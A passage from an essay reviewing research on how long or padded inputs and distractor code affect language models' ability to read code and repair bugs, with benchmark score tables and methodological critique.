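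The prompts also told the models to give only the answer, and the experimenters had already written the start of the reply. A model allowed to copy out the function and then work through it could combine its excellent lexical recall with easy arithmetic. Gemma and Llama models did something close to this without being asked, returning unfinished sums such as 81-43 instead of 38 more often when the function was near the middle of the input. These results therefore describe answers given without any working, whereas current coding models usually reason before they answer.

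### Padding with nothing to read

A model may confuse unrelated functions with the target because they are also code. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that possibility in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the needed information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and padding in between. In one run the model had to recite the information and the question exactly, and in another it had to solve the problem.

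Two of their four tasks relate to code. HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems. In this test, the function's heading and description came before the padding, and the instruction to write the function came after it. In the variable-sum task, the model read the values of 50 variables and then had to add up three of them. The padding was either essays by Paul Graham or whitespace. The table gives the results at 30,000 tokens of padding.

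| Model and task | Solved, no padding | Recited exactly, essays | Solved, essays | Solved, whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | 89.2% | 9.7% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, variable sum | 96% | 83% | 11% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | 91.0% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Mistral-7B, variable sum | 68% | 99% | 2% | 40% |

Mistral recited the 50 variables exactly in 99% of the prompts but added up three of them correctly in only 2%, so recitation errors are far too few to explain the failures at addition. This is a clear case of underuse, although nobody asked the model to recite the values before it did the sum. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence first and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt, its accuracy on school arithmetic problems accompanied by 26,250 tokens of essays rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

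Part of the loss comes from the distance between the information and the question. When the whitespace was moved in front of the information, so that the question followed it directly, Llama lost 18 points instead of 32 on HumanEval, and 20 instead of 48 on the variable sum.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining loss comes from length alone, because whitespace is an unusual kind of padding. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions, and it answered 59.1% correctly with no padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Long runs of whitespace are probably rare in training data, which may be why a small model handles them badly. Du and colleagues still found losses when they hid the padding from attention, but Liu showed that the resulting gap in position numbers lowers accuracy by itself. On Llama and Mistral, the essays usually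 reduced accuracy more than whitespace did, which suggests that content matters as well as length.

Whitespace hurt commercial models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every variable-sum problem at every length. On HumanEval, GPT-4o fell from 68.3% to 65.2% at 30,000 tokens, a difference of about five problems. Gemini lost 11 points at 7,500 tokens but only 2 at 30,000, which looks more like noise than an effect of length, since each experiment ran once. The figures for Claude are hard to use. The paper prints the same numbers for both code-related tasks, probably through a copying error. On multiple-choice questions, Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, worse than guessing among four options, so it may have stopped answering in the required format.

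GPT-4o's score of 68.3% with no padding is also far below the 90.2% that OpenAI reports for it on HumanEval. Splitting each problem into two parts may have made the problems harder even without padding.

### Distractors in longer contexts

Chroma's 2025 report covers more models (18, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5) and tests them across their full context windows. The tests use prose rather than code. Chroma sells a database for searching text, so it benefits when developers retrieve a few passages instead of sending a model the whole text, but it has published the code for its experiments.

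Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, planted a sentence about the best writing tip somebody got from a college classmate, along with distractors such as the best tip from a college professor or the worst tip from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the context. This agrees with what Assogba and Ren had found with far shorter prompts and older models. Some distractors did much more harm than others. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models tended to give a wrong one confidently.

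Accuracy also fell faster as the context got longer when the question and the planted sentence had less in common. This matters for bug reports because they describe symptoms in the user's words. An issue about invoices being wrong by a cent shares almost no words with a function that truncates a number.

Hong and colleagues found that the planted sentence's position had no notable effect. This doesn't contradict SemTrace, because finding a sentence is closer to copying a function than to working out its result.

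They found that all 18 models did better when the filler's sentences were in random order than when the essays were intact, but they don't know why. If this carries over to code, filler made of randomly chosen functions could be easier to ignore than a real module of the same length, and tests that plant facts in such filler would understate the difficulty of working with real code. They also cite a test in which a model has to carry out a fixed number of operations on Python lists amid padding. Padding with list operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding with print statements, which suggests that code resembling the task is harder to ignore, even when it has no net effect.

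### What these tests leave out

Planted tests can isolate a cause only because the code around the needed function is artificial. In a real repository, the neighbouring code shares names, types and purposes with the needed code. Štorek and colleagues deliberately used unrelated filler and expect related code to hurt performance more. Assogba and Ren note that meaningless random names may put models at a disadvantage compared with realistic ones. Unrelated filler may therefore make the tests too easy, while random names may make them too hard, and the overall effect isn't clear. The LongCodeBench experiments, which insert irrelevant code into questions about real projects, are closer to what programmers do.

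The models in these tests also had no tools. A coding agent that needed the value of `dyhgfp_471296()` could run the function, and one that needed its definition could search for the name. A score of 5% on SemTrace therefore doesn't show how well an agent with a Python interpreter would do on the same questions. Length and distractors would still matter for code that the agent can't easily run, or when it must predict what a change will affect.

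The code tests are short by present standards, at 8,000, 16,000 and 30,000 tokens. By comparison, Anthropic's simulated login fix uses nearly 20,000 tokens. None of the tests can detect a myopic edit, because the model reports a value or writes a single function and never has to change one file to match another.

### Models from 2026

The best newer models have mostly overcome the weakness that Assogba and Ren measured. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models 320 records of earlier Python computations, about 120,000 tokens in all, and an eight-step program to trace. At each step the model had to find a record whose function behaved as required and whose input matched, then use the recorded output to look for the next one. Some of the wrong functions gave the same result as the right one on the recorded example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, working without tools, got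 all eight records and the final result right in 94% of the problems. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini solved about half of the three-step problems at 8,000 tokens with five distractors, even with three attempts.

The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.6-sol probably does better partly because it reasons at length before it answers, which lets it do the lookups one at a time. The 2024 models had to do them all at once.

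The same model did much worse at finding programs that do the same thing. Given 200 Python programs, about 100,000 tokens, it found all five matching pairs in 44% of the problems. Each program had near-copies with slightly different behaviour, so programs that looked alike didn't necessarily do the same thing. Pham and colleagues didn't run a version with fewer programs, so the low score could come from the length, the distractors or the difficulty of comparing programs. Tools didn't reliably help. With a coding agent called OpenCode, GPT-5.6-sol didn't find all the pairs in any problem, while its best set-up found them all in 52% of problems.

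Other 2026 models scored far lower. Without tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 10% across the benchmark's four tasks, GLM-5.3 averaged 9.5% and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0%.

Similar passages remain a problem in very long contexts. According to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), MRCR v2 tests models on conversations that include several identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. This is somewhat like finding the fourth of eight functions with the same name. With eight such requests, the coding-tool vendor CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 98.1% for 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 83.1% for 64,000 to 128,000. Near a million tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76%, GPT-5.4 at 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5%. Both sets of scores come from blogs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

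None of these 2026 tests varies the position of the needed code in the context while requiring the model to work out what that code does. It is therefore unclear whether the position effect in SemTrace has shrunk along with the trouble over chains of calls. It is also unclear whether neutral padding harms large models, because Liu's repeat of that experiment used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

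## Tests on real code at increasing length

Other researchers give the model more and more of a real project, up to a million tokens, instead of adding artificial filler. This makes the effect of length harder to isolate, because a project that fills a million tokens also differs from a small one in other ways.

### Questions and repairs up to a million tokens

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) has two tasks built from issues in public Python projects, at six lengths from 32,000 tokens to a million. The question task, LongCodeQA, has 443 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model receives all of a project's files in alphabetical order, followed by a question the developers had settled while discussing an issue, such as how a function behaves. GPT-4 wrote the questions from those discussions, and the researchers then dropped every question GPT-4 could answer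 without seeing the code.

The repair task, LongSWE-Bench, has 600 bugs, 100 at each length. The prompt contains the issue, the files the developers changed to fix it, and enough random files from the same project to reach the target length. The model writes a patch in a single attempt, without tools, and unit tests are used to check whether it works. This is an oracle setting with padding, because the files to edit are always in the prompt.

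| Percent correct | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: GPT-4.1 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Questions: Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 40.0 |
| Questions: Jamba 1.5 Large | 69.0 | 72.8 | 54.2 | – | – |
| Repairs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Repairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
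| Repairs: GPT-4o | 11 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Repairs: GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Longer inputs did little harm to most models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored higher at a million tokens than at 32,000, and the three Gemini models stayed between 63% and 76% throughout. The scores of Qwen2.5-14B and Jamba 1.5 Large fell sharply at the longest input each was given. Harder questions can't explain Qwen's fall to 40%, because GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the same 50 questions correctly.

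The smaller ups and downs probably come from differences in the questions. Each length seems to use different projects, since the six project counts, including 27 at 32,000 tokens and 9 at a million, add up to the total of 98. All eight models that ran at both 128,000 and 256,000 tokens did worse at 256,000, and all six that also ran at 512,000 did better there than at 256,000. A length effect wouldn't disappear when the context doubled, so the 65 questions at 256,000 tokens were probably harder than the others.

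Repair scores fell further. In the benchmark's best-known result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 29% to 19% at 64,000 tokens, 15% at 128,000 and 3% at 256,000. The last drop is doubtful because many of the 256,000-token prompts may not have fitted in the model's context window. They averaged 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 260,000 tokens, and Anthropic sold the model with a window of 200,000, although the paper gives 256,000. The earlier drops don't have this problem.

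Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 22% and 25% of the bugs with prompts of up to 256,000 tokens, then 12% at 512,000 and 7% at a million. All of these prompts fit its window, so the decline is due either to length or to bugs being harder in larger projects. GPT-4.1 scored near zero at every length for some other reason, perhaps the patch format that the prompt required.

### Which reading tasks suffer

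When a repair fails, the model may have misread the code or written a bad patch. *LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests reading alone. It gave nine models up to 128,000 tokens of real files from 116 Python projects. The projects all date from June 2024 or later, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The test has eight tasks with about 500 examples each. Scores measure how much of the right answer the model returned, with partial credit for code that is close.

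| Task | GPT-4o, up to 8,000 tokens | GPT-4o, 64,000 to 128,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 8,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64,000 to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name every function in the code | 85.4 | 31.4 | 88.2 | 15.5 |
| Find the lines that change a given variable | 92.0 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 22.7 |
| Find the function that fits a description | 80.5 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 22.1 |
| Find the functions that a given function calls | 65.4 | 74.6 | 68.1 | 10.0 |
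| Find functions similar to a given one | 72.5 | 34.4 | 66.4 | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that performance drops dramatically beyond 32,000 tokens. This is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o held its score on three of these five tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed much the same pattern. Claude's decline also began far earlier, with its score for finding a described function falling from 81.2 to 38.3 as soon as the code passed 8,000 tokens. That drop is hard to reconcile with its 71.7% on LongCodeQA at 128,000 tokens, and may have as much to do with how Claude formatted its answers as with the code it read.

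GPT-4o did worse as the input grew on the two tasks that grow with the code. A longer input has more functions to name, which makes the correct answer longer, and more functions that look like the right match but aren't. When Li and colleagues read GPT-4o's wrong answers on the tasks about relations between functions, they found that it often returned functions that resembled the right one in structure or wording but did something different, or even the opposite. This is distraction in the strict sense. In the billing code, it would mean returning the old currency converter's rounding function instead of `round_money()`.

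Identifying the functions that `invoices.py` calls is close to what a model must do to avoid a myopic edit. GPT-4o's score on that task was middling at the start and didn't fall as the input got longer. Its score was about 50 when it had to name the functions that code not yet written would need to call. Most of the difficulty was already present at 8,000 tokens.

### Taking away the answer options

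Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because the options contain words that the model can look for in the code. An IBM team tested this in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*. They reused LongCodeBench's Python questions and wrote new ones for Java and for COBOL, an old business language still used in many financial and government systems. One COBOL set comes from the public program that prices Medicare hospital claims, and the other comes from IBM's internal transaction software. The Java questions cover four popular open-source projects, including Elasticsearch and Kafka.

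The team asked each question with the options in shuffled order, averaging the results over several runs. They also asked it without options, and a second model judged the written answers. On Python at 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% with options and 42.5% without. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 79.3% and 46.7%. The gap is large, but length didn't cause or widen it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on all four sets at every length up to 512,000 tokens. Each cell shows its score with options, then its score without them.

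| Question set | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77.0 / 53.1 | 76.1 / 54.3 | 76.6 / 44.7 |
| COBOL, Medicare | 98.4 / 62.3 | 98.6 / 57.1 | 94.0 / 32.0 |
| COBOL, IBM internal | 73.1 / 50.0 | 88.0 / 50.7 | 93.7 / 52.6 |
| Java | 78.1 / 64.0 | 79.0 / 73.7 | 78.1 / 55.3 |

The IBM team reads the gap as evidence that models recognize a right answer more easily than they work one out. That is probably part of the explanation. Another part may be that the questions were written to go with four options, and without them a question can be too vague to have a single right answer. On Java the gap was sometimes small. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 81.6% with options and 77.2% without.

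The team's own figures don't support the substantial drop that the abstract also reports from shuffling the options. Rando and colleagues had already put the correct option in a random position. On the same Python questions, GPT-4o scored two to four points lower in the IBM runs than in the runs by Rando and colleagues, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored one to nine points higher.

The Medicare set shows the clearest loss at long context lengths. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 71.4% at 256,000 tokens to 32.0% at 512,000, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 69.6% to 38.0%. With options, both still scored 94%, so a multiple-choice test alone would have shown almost none of this loss.

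IBM's internal COBOL code gave the opposite result. When given answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73.1% at 32,000 tokens to 93.7% at 512,000, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better with more code. This is evidence against a general length effect, but it doesn't prove that more code helps. The percentages at 32,000 tokens fit a set of only 26 questions, so 73.1% means an average of 19 right answers. Because all four models improved together, the most likely reason is that the questions at the longer lengths were easier. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 50% at every length.

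The Java results deserve the most weight because the same 114 questions appear at all six lengths. When the questions came with answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% from 32,000 tokens to a million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's between 80% and 88%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large changed by less than three points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Smaller open models lost accuracy at 128,000 tokens, the longest input they could take. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 89.5% to 65.8%, and Mistral Small from 85.1% to 67.5%.

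The IBM team made the shorter versions by cutting the code off at the target length, which may have removed the code that a question was about. Having that code in the longer versions could have offset any harm from the extra length, leaving the scores flat. Some of the Java questions may also need little code, since they ask about things like exception handling, packaging and features of particular Java versions.

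### Inserting one relevant or irrelevant piece of code

In another experiment, the IBM team placed the code that answers the question at the start, middle or end of the context, keeping the question and length the same. They ran this experiment only on models with public weights.

Most models did best when the needed code came at the end. Llama 3.1 405B, writing its own answers about Java at 128,000 tokens, got 52.6% right with the code at the start, 58.8% with it in the middle and 64.0% with it at the end. On the internal COBOL questions, IBM's own small model, Granite 4 8B, scored 20%, 32% and 69% for the same positions. Performance was worst with the code at the start, as training on nearby text predicts, whereas a U-shaped position bias would make it worst in the middle. Qwen3-30B-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, hardly changed with position, scoring 69%, 65% and 71%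 on the same COBOL questions.

In the other half of the experiment, the researchers kept the needed code in place and added a snippet unrelated to the question. Scores mostly held steady, although the abstract describes "brittle behavior in the presence of irrelevant cues". At 128,000 tokens with options, Llama 3.1 405B scored between 76% and 78% on Java wherever the snippet went, compared with 76.3% on the plain questions. Granite and Qwen3 scored higher than on the plain questions, probably because this experiment made sure that the needed code was present. Mistral Small scored lower, but at 32,000 tokens it scored lower still when the inserted code was the relevant piece, so the snippet's irrelevance isn't the reason.

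Scores on open-ended answers were less stable. Granite's score on Java at 128,000 tokens fell from 51.8% on the plain questions to 47.4% with the irrelevant snippet at the start and 39.5% with it at the end. Adding one snippet unlike the needed code is still a mild test, because in the theory and the planted tests the damage came from text that resembled that code.

### Agents that must expose a bug

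Coding agents choose what to read, so researchers can't simply lengthen their prompt. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of code behind a bug. They planted bugs in six real Java projects, told the agent each bug's type and location, and asked it to write a test that exposed the bug. In the billing example, the agent would get the location of the faulty line in `money.py` and have to write a test with an invoice whose total came out a cent short.

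The benchmark has 1,300 cases. Before planting each bug, the researchers ran one of the project's existing tests and recorded every function it reached. They call this list the execution context and measure its length in functions, up to 150. This differs from the usual sense of context as text given to a model. The agent received the list as a hint in half of the runs.

To study length, Qi and colleagues took 400 cases with the same type of bug, a condition that lets the wrong inputs through, and sorted them into four groups of 100.

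| Share of bugs exposed | 1–40 functions | 41–70 | 71–120 | 121–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4, list supplied | 80% | 76% | 64% | 52% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, no list | 80% | 72% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, list supplied | 76% | 68% | 56% | 40% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, no list | 72% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Success declined in the same way for all six combinations of agent and model tested. But it fell just as fast when the agent never saw the list, so reading a longer list can't be the cause. Across a larger sample of 900 cases, having the list raised success by two to five points. The task itself grows with the number of functions, because to reach a bug that lies behind 130 functions, a test must set up more objects in the right state and follow more conditions. The agent probably also reads more files, but the benchmark's results don't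 separate the effect of that reading from the effect of the extra work. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, which may have cut off some of the longer cases.

A related experiment makes a cleaner comparison by keeping each bug and rewriting the code around it, for example by passing values through extra helper functions. Codex exposed 80% of the bugs after one rewrite and 59% after ten. The type of bug and the kind of failure stayed the same, so the decline comes from the surrounding code. The rewrites made that code more tangled as well as longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

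### Longer or just harder?

In nearly all of these tests, the short and long cases come from different code, so a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for an effect of length. For example, if a benchmark takes its short cases from a small shop's billing code and its long ones from a bank's, a model might do worse on the bank's code because the prompts are longer or because the bugs are harder. The scores alone can't distinguish these causes. The long cases can also be easier, which would hide any harm from length, as may have happened with IBM's internal COBOL.

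Other properties of the code can matter more than total length. Rando and colleagues split the questions at each length by the average size of the project's files. Gemini 2 Flash did better on the half with larger files at five of the six lengths, and at 512,000 tokens the gap was nearly 40 points. The result was unexpected, and the gap is much larger than most of the benchmark's score changes between one length and the next.

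Difficulty alone can also cause the decline in performance that people attribute to length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept most of its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in several ways. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simpler versions, but the performance of all of them collapsed as the difficulty rose. These tasks aren't specifically about code.

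*ProgramDistill* (2026) looked for the two causes in the records of agents that had to make a series of repairs, each depending on others. Deeper series had longer prompts and lower scores, but length can't fully explain the lower scores. Most of the growth in prompt size occurred by a depth of four, while scores kept falling beyond it. Among runs with prompts of similar size, agents still did worse on deeper tasks. Within a single task, runs with longer prompts did very slightly better (a correlation of +0.11). This doesn't show that length is harmless, because an agent that reads more may do so for good reasons.

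A longer text can also do worse because it leaves out needed information. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a short description with a wordy one that contained the same facts, and agents of every size down to a 4-billion-parameter model got full marks with either. On a harder task, agents failed with the wordy version, but a check showed that it omitted exact names the task required, so the failure was not evidence of a length effect.

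A better design would give every model the same task at every length. LongSWE-Bench could do this with a small change, because its prompts already consist of the files to edit plus random files from the same project. An experimenter could take one issue and add files in stages, so that each longer prompt contains all of the shorter one. Only large projects have enough files to reach a million tokens, but padding with code from elsewhere would make the needed files easier to pick out. Running the series twice, once with random files and once with files that resemble the ones to edit, would separate the effect of length from that of distraction. Running the same issue several times at each length would show how much the results vary by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains that comparing results item by item also leaves less uncertainty than comparing two averages.

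*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested the effect of added context on a small scale, using 1,055 self-contained programming problems. Adding irrelevant material to the prompt made both Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b reason much less before answering. When the problem came after earlier turns of conversation, Qwen wrote about a quarter as many reasoning tokens as it did for the problem alone. If this also happens in long coding sessions, some errors that look like poor reading may come from the model ending its reasoning too soon.

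### How far the tests reach

Models have moved faster than the benchmarks. The newest models in each set of published results are these:

| Work | Longest input | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 128,000 tokens | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Rando and colleagues | 1 million tokens | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* | 1 million tokens (Java) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
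| Qi and colleagues | 150 functions | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

*OctoLong* (2026) ran LongCodeQA on 18 open-weight models as recently as August, but left out its parts that average more than 128,000 tokens. There seem to be no published results on real code at increasing length for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Companies' published results suggest that finding things in long inputs has become much easier. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, reports a score of 96.3% on MRCR v2 with eight similar requests and 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But MRCR v2 is the only long-context test on the page, and it tests copying, which code models could already do well in 2025. The page doesn't break down its coding scores by length.

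Anthropic's figures come from GraphWalks, in which the prompt lists the links of a large network and the model must follow them from a given point. This is closer to tracing calls from file to file. Claude Mythos 5, from the same generation as Claude Fable 5, scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. So in mid-2026 even one of the strongest models scored lower when the input grew fourfold, though the prompt stated every link.

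## Repair experiments that vary the code supplied

Some repair experiments give a model the same bug several times and change only the code supplied with it. For the billing bug, every prompt would contain the complaint about invoices and name `money.py` as the file to change. One prompt would include only that file, another would add `invoices.py` and `refunds.py`, and a third would cut `money.py` down to `round_money()`. Any difference in the results would come from the code supplied or from chance.

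These experiments use oracle settings, so they don't test whether the model can find the file to fix. When the prompt names `money.py`, the model is unlikely to patch `invoices.py` instead. Irrelevant code may have a larger effect on an agent that has to find the file itself than these experiments suggest.

### Sixty-one versions of one prompt

Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write one patch, without tools, for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They varied which files the prompt contained, which functions or classes it named, and which lines it marked. They combined three sets of files with four options for functions or classes and five for lines, and added a prompt with no code, for a total of 61 versions.

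The smallest set held only the files that the developers changed, usually one. A larger set added every file that imports one of these files or is imported by one. For the remaining set, a model picked extra files by their paths. That model also saw the correct files, functions and lines, which no real tool would have.

| Files in the prompt | Average tokens | Resolved, nothing named or marked | Resolved, average of all 20 versions |
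|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.6% | – |
| Only the files to change | 12,131 | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| Plus files linked by imports | 96,237 | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| Plus files that a model chose | 58,273 | 60.6% | 60.9% |

The best version, which combined the model-chosen files with model-picked functions and the exact lines that the developers changed, resolved 63.4%. The worst version that included any files resolved 55.2%. Including the right files raised the score by more than 50 points, and everything else the experimenters varied moved it within a range of about eight points.

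Newer models show the same jump on newer issues. In *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 went from 8.7% without code to 49.3% with the files to change, on 300 issues from January 2025 or later. These jumps overstate what an oracle would add to a tool that can search, because they start from a model that sees no code. When Al Awad and Ivanov compared the correct files with a working baseline, the resolution rate rose only from 44.7% to 52.4%, according to *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026).

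The average for the import-linked files is also misleading, because the files for one issue came to 8 million tokens, which alone adds about 16,000 to the average. GPT-5-mini can read only 400,000 tokens, so a second model trimmed the list of files whenever it was too long. With outliers removed, the median was about 54,000 tokens for the import-linked files and 42,000 for the model-chosen ones. The typical prompt was therefore much shorter than the lengths at which LongCodeBench found its largest drops.

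Naming functions and marking lines added very little text, because both only point to code already in the prompt. Naming the functions the developers changed raised the score by an average of 9 issues out of 500. Marking the exact lines they changed made no difference on average. Marking ten more lines on either side lowered the score by about 3 issues, and marking the lines connected to the bug through variables and conditions lowered it by nearly 4.

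Sepidband and colleagues conclude that a model needs broad context to understand a bug but precise marks to edit the code, because extra marked lines make it less clear what to change. That is plausible, and wider marks lowered the score in more than half of the comparisons. But the average loss was under one percentage point, and in their own tests none of the wider marks differed significantly from the exact ones.

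They also report that additional context made things worse in 61 of 177 comparisons. However, 71 of the 177 compared two ways of choosing context, such as import-linked against model-chosen files. The other 106 compared more context with less, and in a recount of their full results, more context did worse in 44 of them.

| What the longer version added | Comparisons | Longer version did worse |
|---|---|---|
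| More files | 40 | 7 |
| More named functions | 30 | 15 |
| More marked lines | 36 | 22 |

Only the top row involves much extra text, and there the longer version usually did better. Many of the losses are small, such as 296 issues against 297.

### How extra context changed a fix

One loss was on `sympy-11618`, an issue from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user asks for the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). If the missing coordinate counts as zero, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, and the distance is √5. SymPy returned 1 because its code paired up the coordinates and silently dropped the unpaired one.

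When the prompt named only the function to change, GPT-5-mini correctly padded the shorter point with zeros. When the prompt also named related geometry code, such as the classes `Point2D` and `Point3D`, the model edited the same lines but made the function raise an error for points of different dimensions. That would be reasonable in some geometry libraries, but it was the wrong fix for this issue. The extra names were accurate, but they seem to have changed how the model interpreted the bug.

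Extra code helped in `django-12774`, an issue from the website framework Django. Django's `in_bulk()` function, which looks up records by a field whose values must be unique, wrongly rejected fields whose uniqueness a developer had declared through a separate constraint. When given only the file to change, the model wrote its own rough check of the constraints. When also given the import-linked files, it used `total_unique_constraints`, Django's existing list of the constraints that count, and fixed the bug correctly. A model given `round_money()` benefits in the same way if it calls that function instead of writing a new rounding rule.

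Extra code can also lead a model to change too much. `django-11299` needed a small, local fix, and GPT-5-mini made it correctly when given only one file. When given related files as well, it rewrote a larger block and broke the indentation. *Refine After Generation* (2026) measured patch size under different kinds of context. Patches were largest when the model received a fixed window of code and smallest when it received code organized around the repair. The study also found larger patches where models resolved more issues, so a larger patch isn't always a sign of distraction.

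Each of these cases rests on one attempt per prompt. On a second try, GPT-5-mini might have written the wrong SymPy patch from the shorter prompt, and the case would then show nothing about context. Sepidband and colleagues infer that a tool should adapt the context to the bug because different prompts resolve different issues. That inference has the same weakness, because repeated runs of an identical prompt also resolve different issues.

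### Keeping only the code to be edited

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, cut code out of the files to be changed. The study used 70 of the 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose fix touches at least two files, excluding one because the developers' own patch failed its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one set of edits per issue, with up to two more rounds to correct edits that didn't match the existing code. A program turned the edits into a patch so that formatting mistakes would not decide the result. Before running the model, Sam-Bodden checked that every version of the context contained the lines that the developers' fix replaces.

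| Context | Average tokens | Issues resolved | Tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 | 93,700 |
| The edited functions and classes, plus outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 | 26,300 |
| The edited functions and classes alone | 6,876 | 25 of 70 | 19,300 |

The outlines listed the names and signatures of the other code in each file. Before collecting any data, Sam-Bodden registered the prediction that the outlines would beat deletion, but they did not.

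The last column divides all the context tokens, including those for issues the model failed, by the number of issues it resolved. For whole files, 70 prompts of 25,426 tokens total about 1.78 million, which divided by 19 gives 93,700. If failures weren't counted, a method could look efficient by shortening the context of bugs it never fixes. The figure excludes the model's output and the prompts for the correction rounds, so it understates total token use.

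The model resolved six more issues when given only the edited units than when given the whole files, but this is weak evidence that shorter context improves repair. The two versions produced the same outcome on 62 issues. Of the other eight, the model resolved seven only with the short version and one only with the whole files. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The study had registered a different comparison, and Sam-Bodden doesn't claim this one as a result.

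Besides being short, the short versions showed the model where to edit, because they contained exactly the functions that the developers had changed. The whole files gave no such hint. For the billing bug, the short version would contain `round_money()` and little else, so the function to fix would be obvious. When an issue needs changes in several places, the short version also reveals all of them, including any that a model making a partial fix would miss.

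Other experiments suggest that such a hint can make a large difference. *SWE-sweep* (2026) asked agents to fix many bugs in a project in a single run. Adding line ranges to the issue reports in the prompt raised the share of bugs fixed by Luna, a weaker model, from 43.8% to 82.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which fixed 75.3% with the issue reports alone, gained only slightly. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, naming the right functions added about two points. These figures don't show how much of the six-issue gap came from the hint, but they make it hard to attribute the gap to length.

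The comparison between deletion and outlines is cleaner, because both versions revealed the location in the same way. It supports the narrower conclusion that a bare list of the surrounding names and signatures didn't help the model write the edit.

Replacing the edited code with a description works much worse. In a separate test, Sam-Bodden asked 45 questions about the behaviour of 15 Python classes, based on the tests that came with them. Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a prose summary of about 170 tokens, whether a strong model or a 3-billion-parameter one wrote the summary.

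### How much do identical runs differ?

Sam-Bodden reran the edited-units version with the same prompts. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was zero, so the results should have been identical, but the model resolved 23 issues instead of 25. Four issues it had resolved the first time now failed, and two it had failed now passed, so 6 of 70 outcomes, or about 9%, changed with no change in context. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute such differences to slight variations in how the servers running the models round numbers and group requests.

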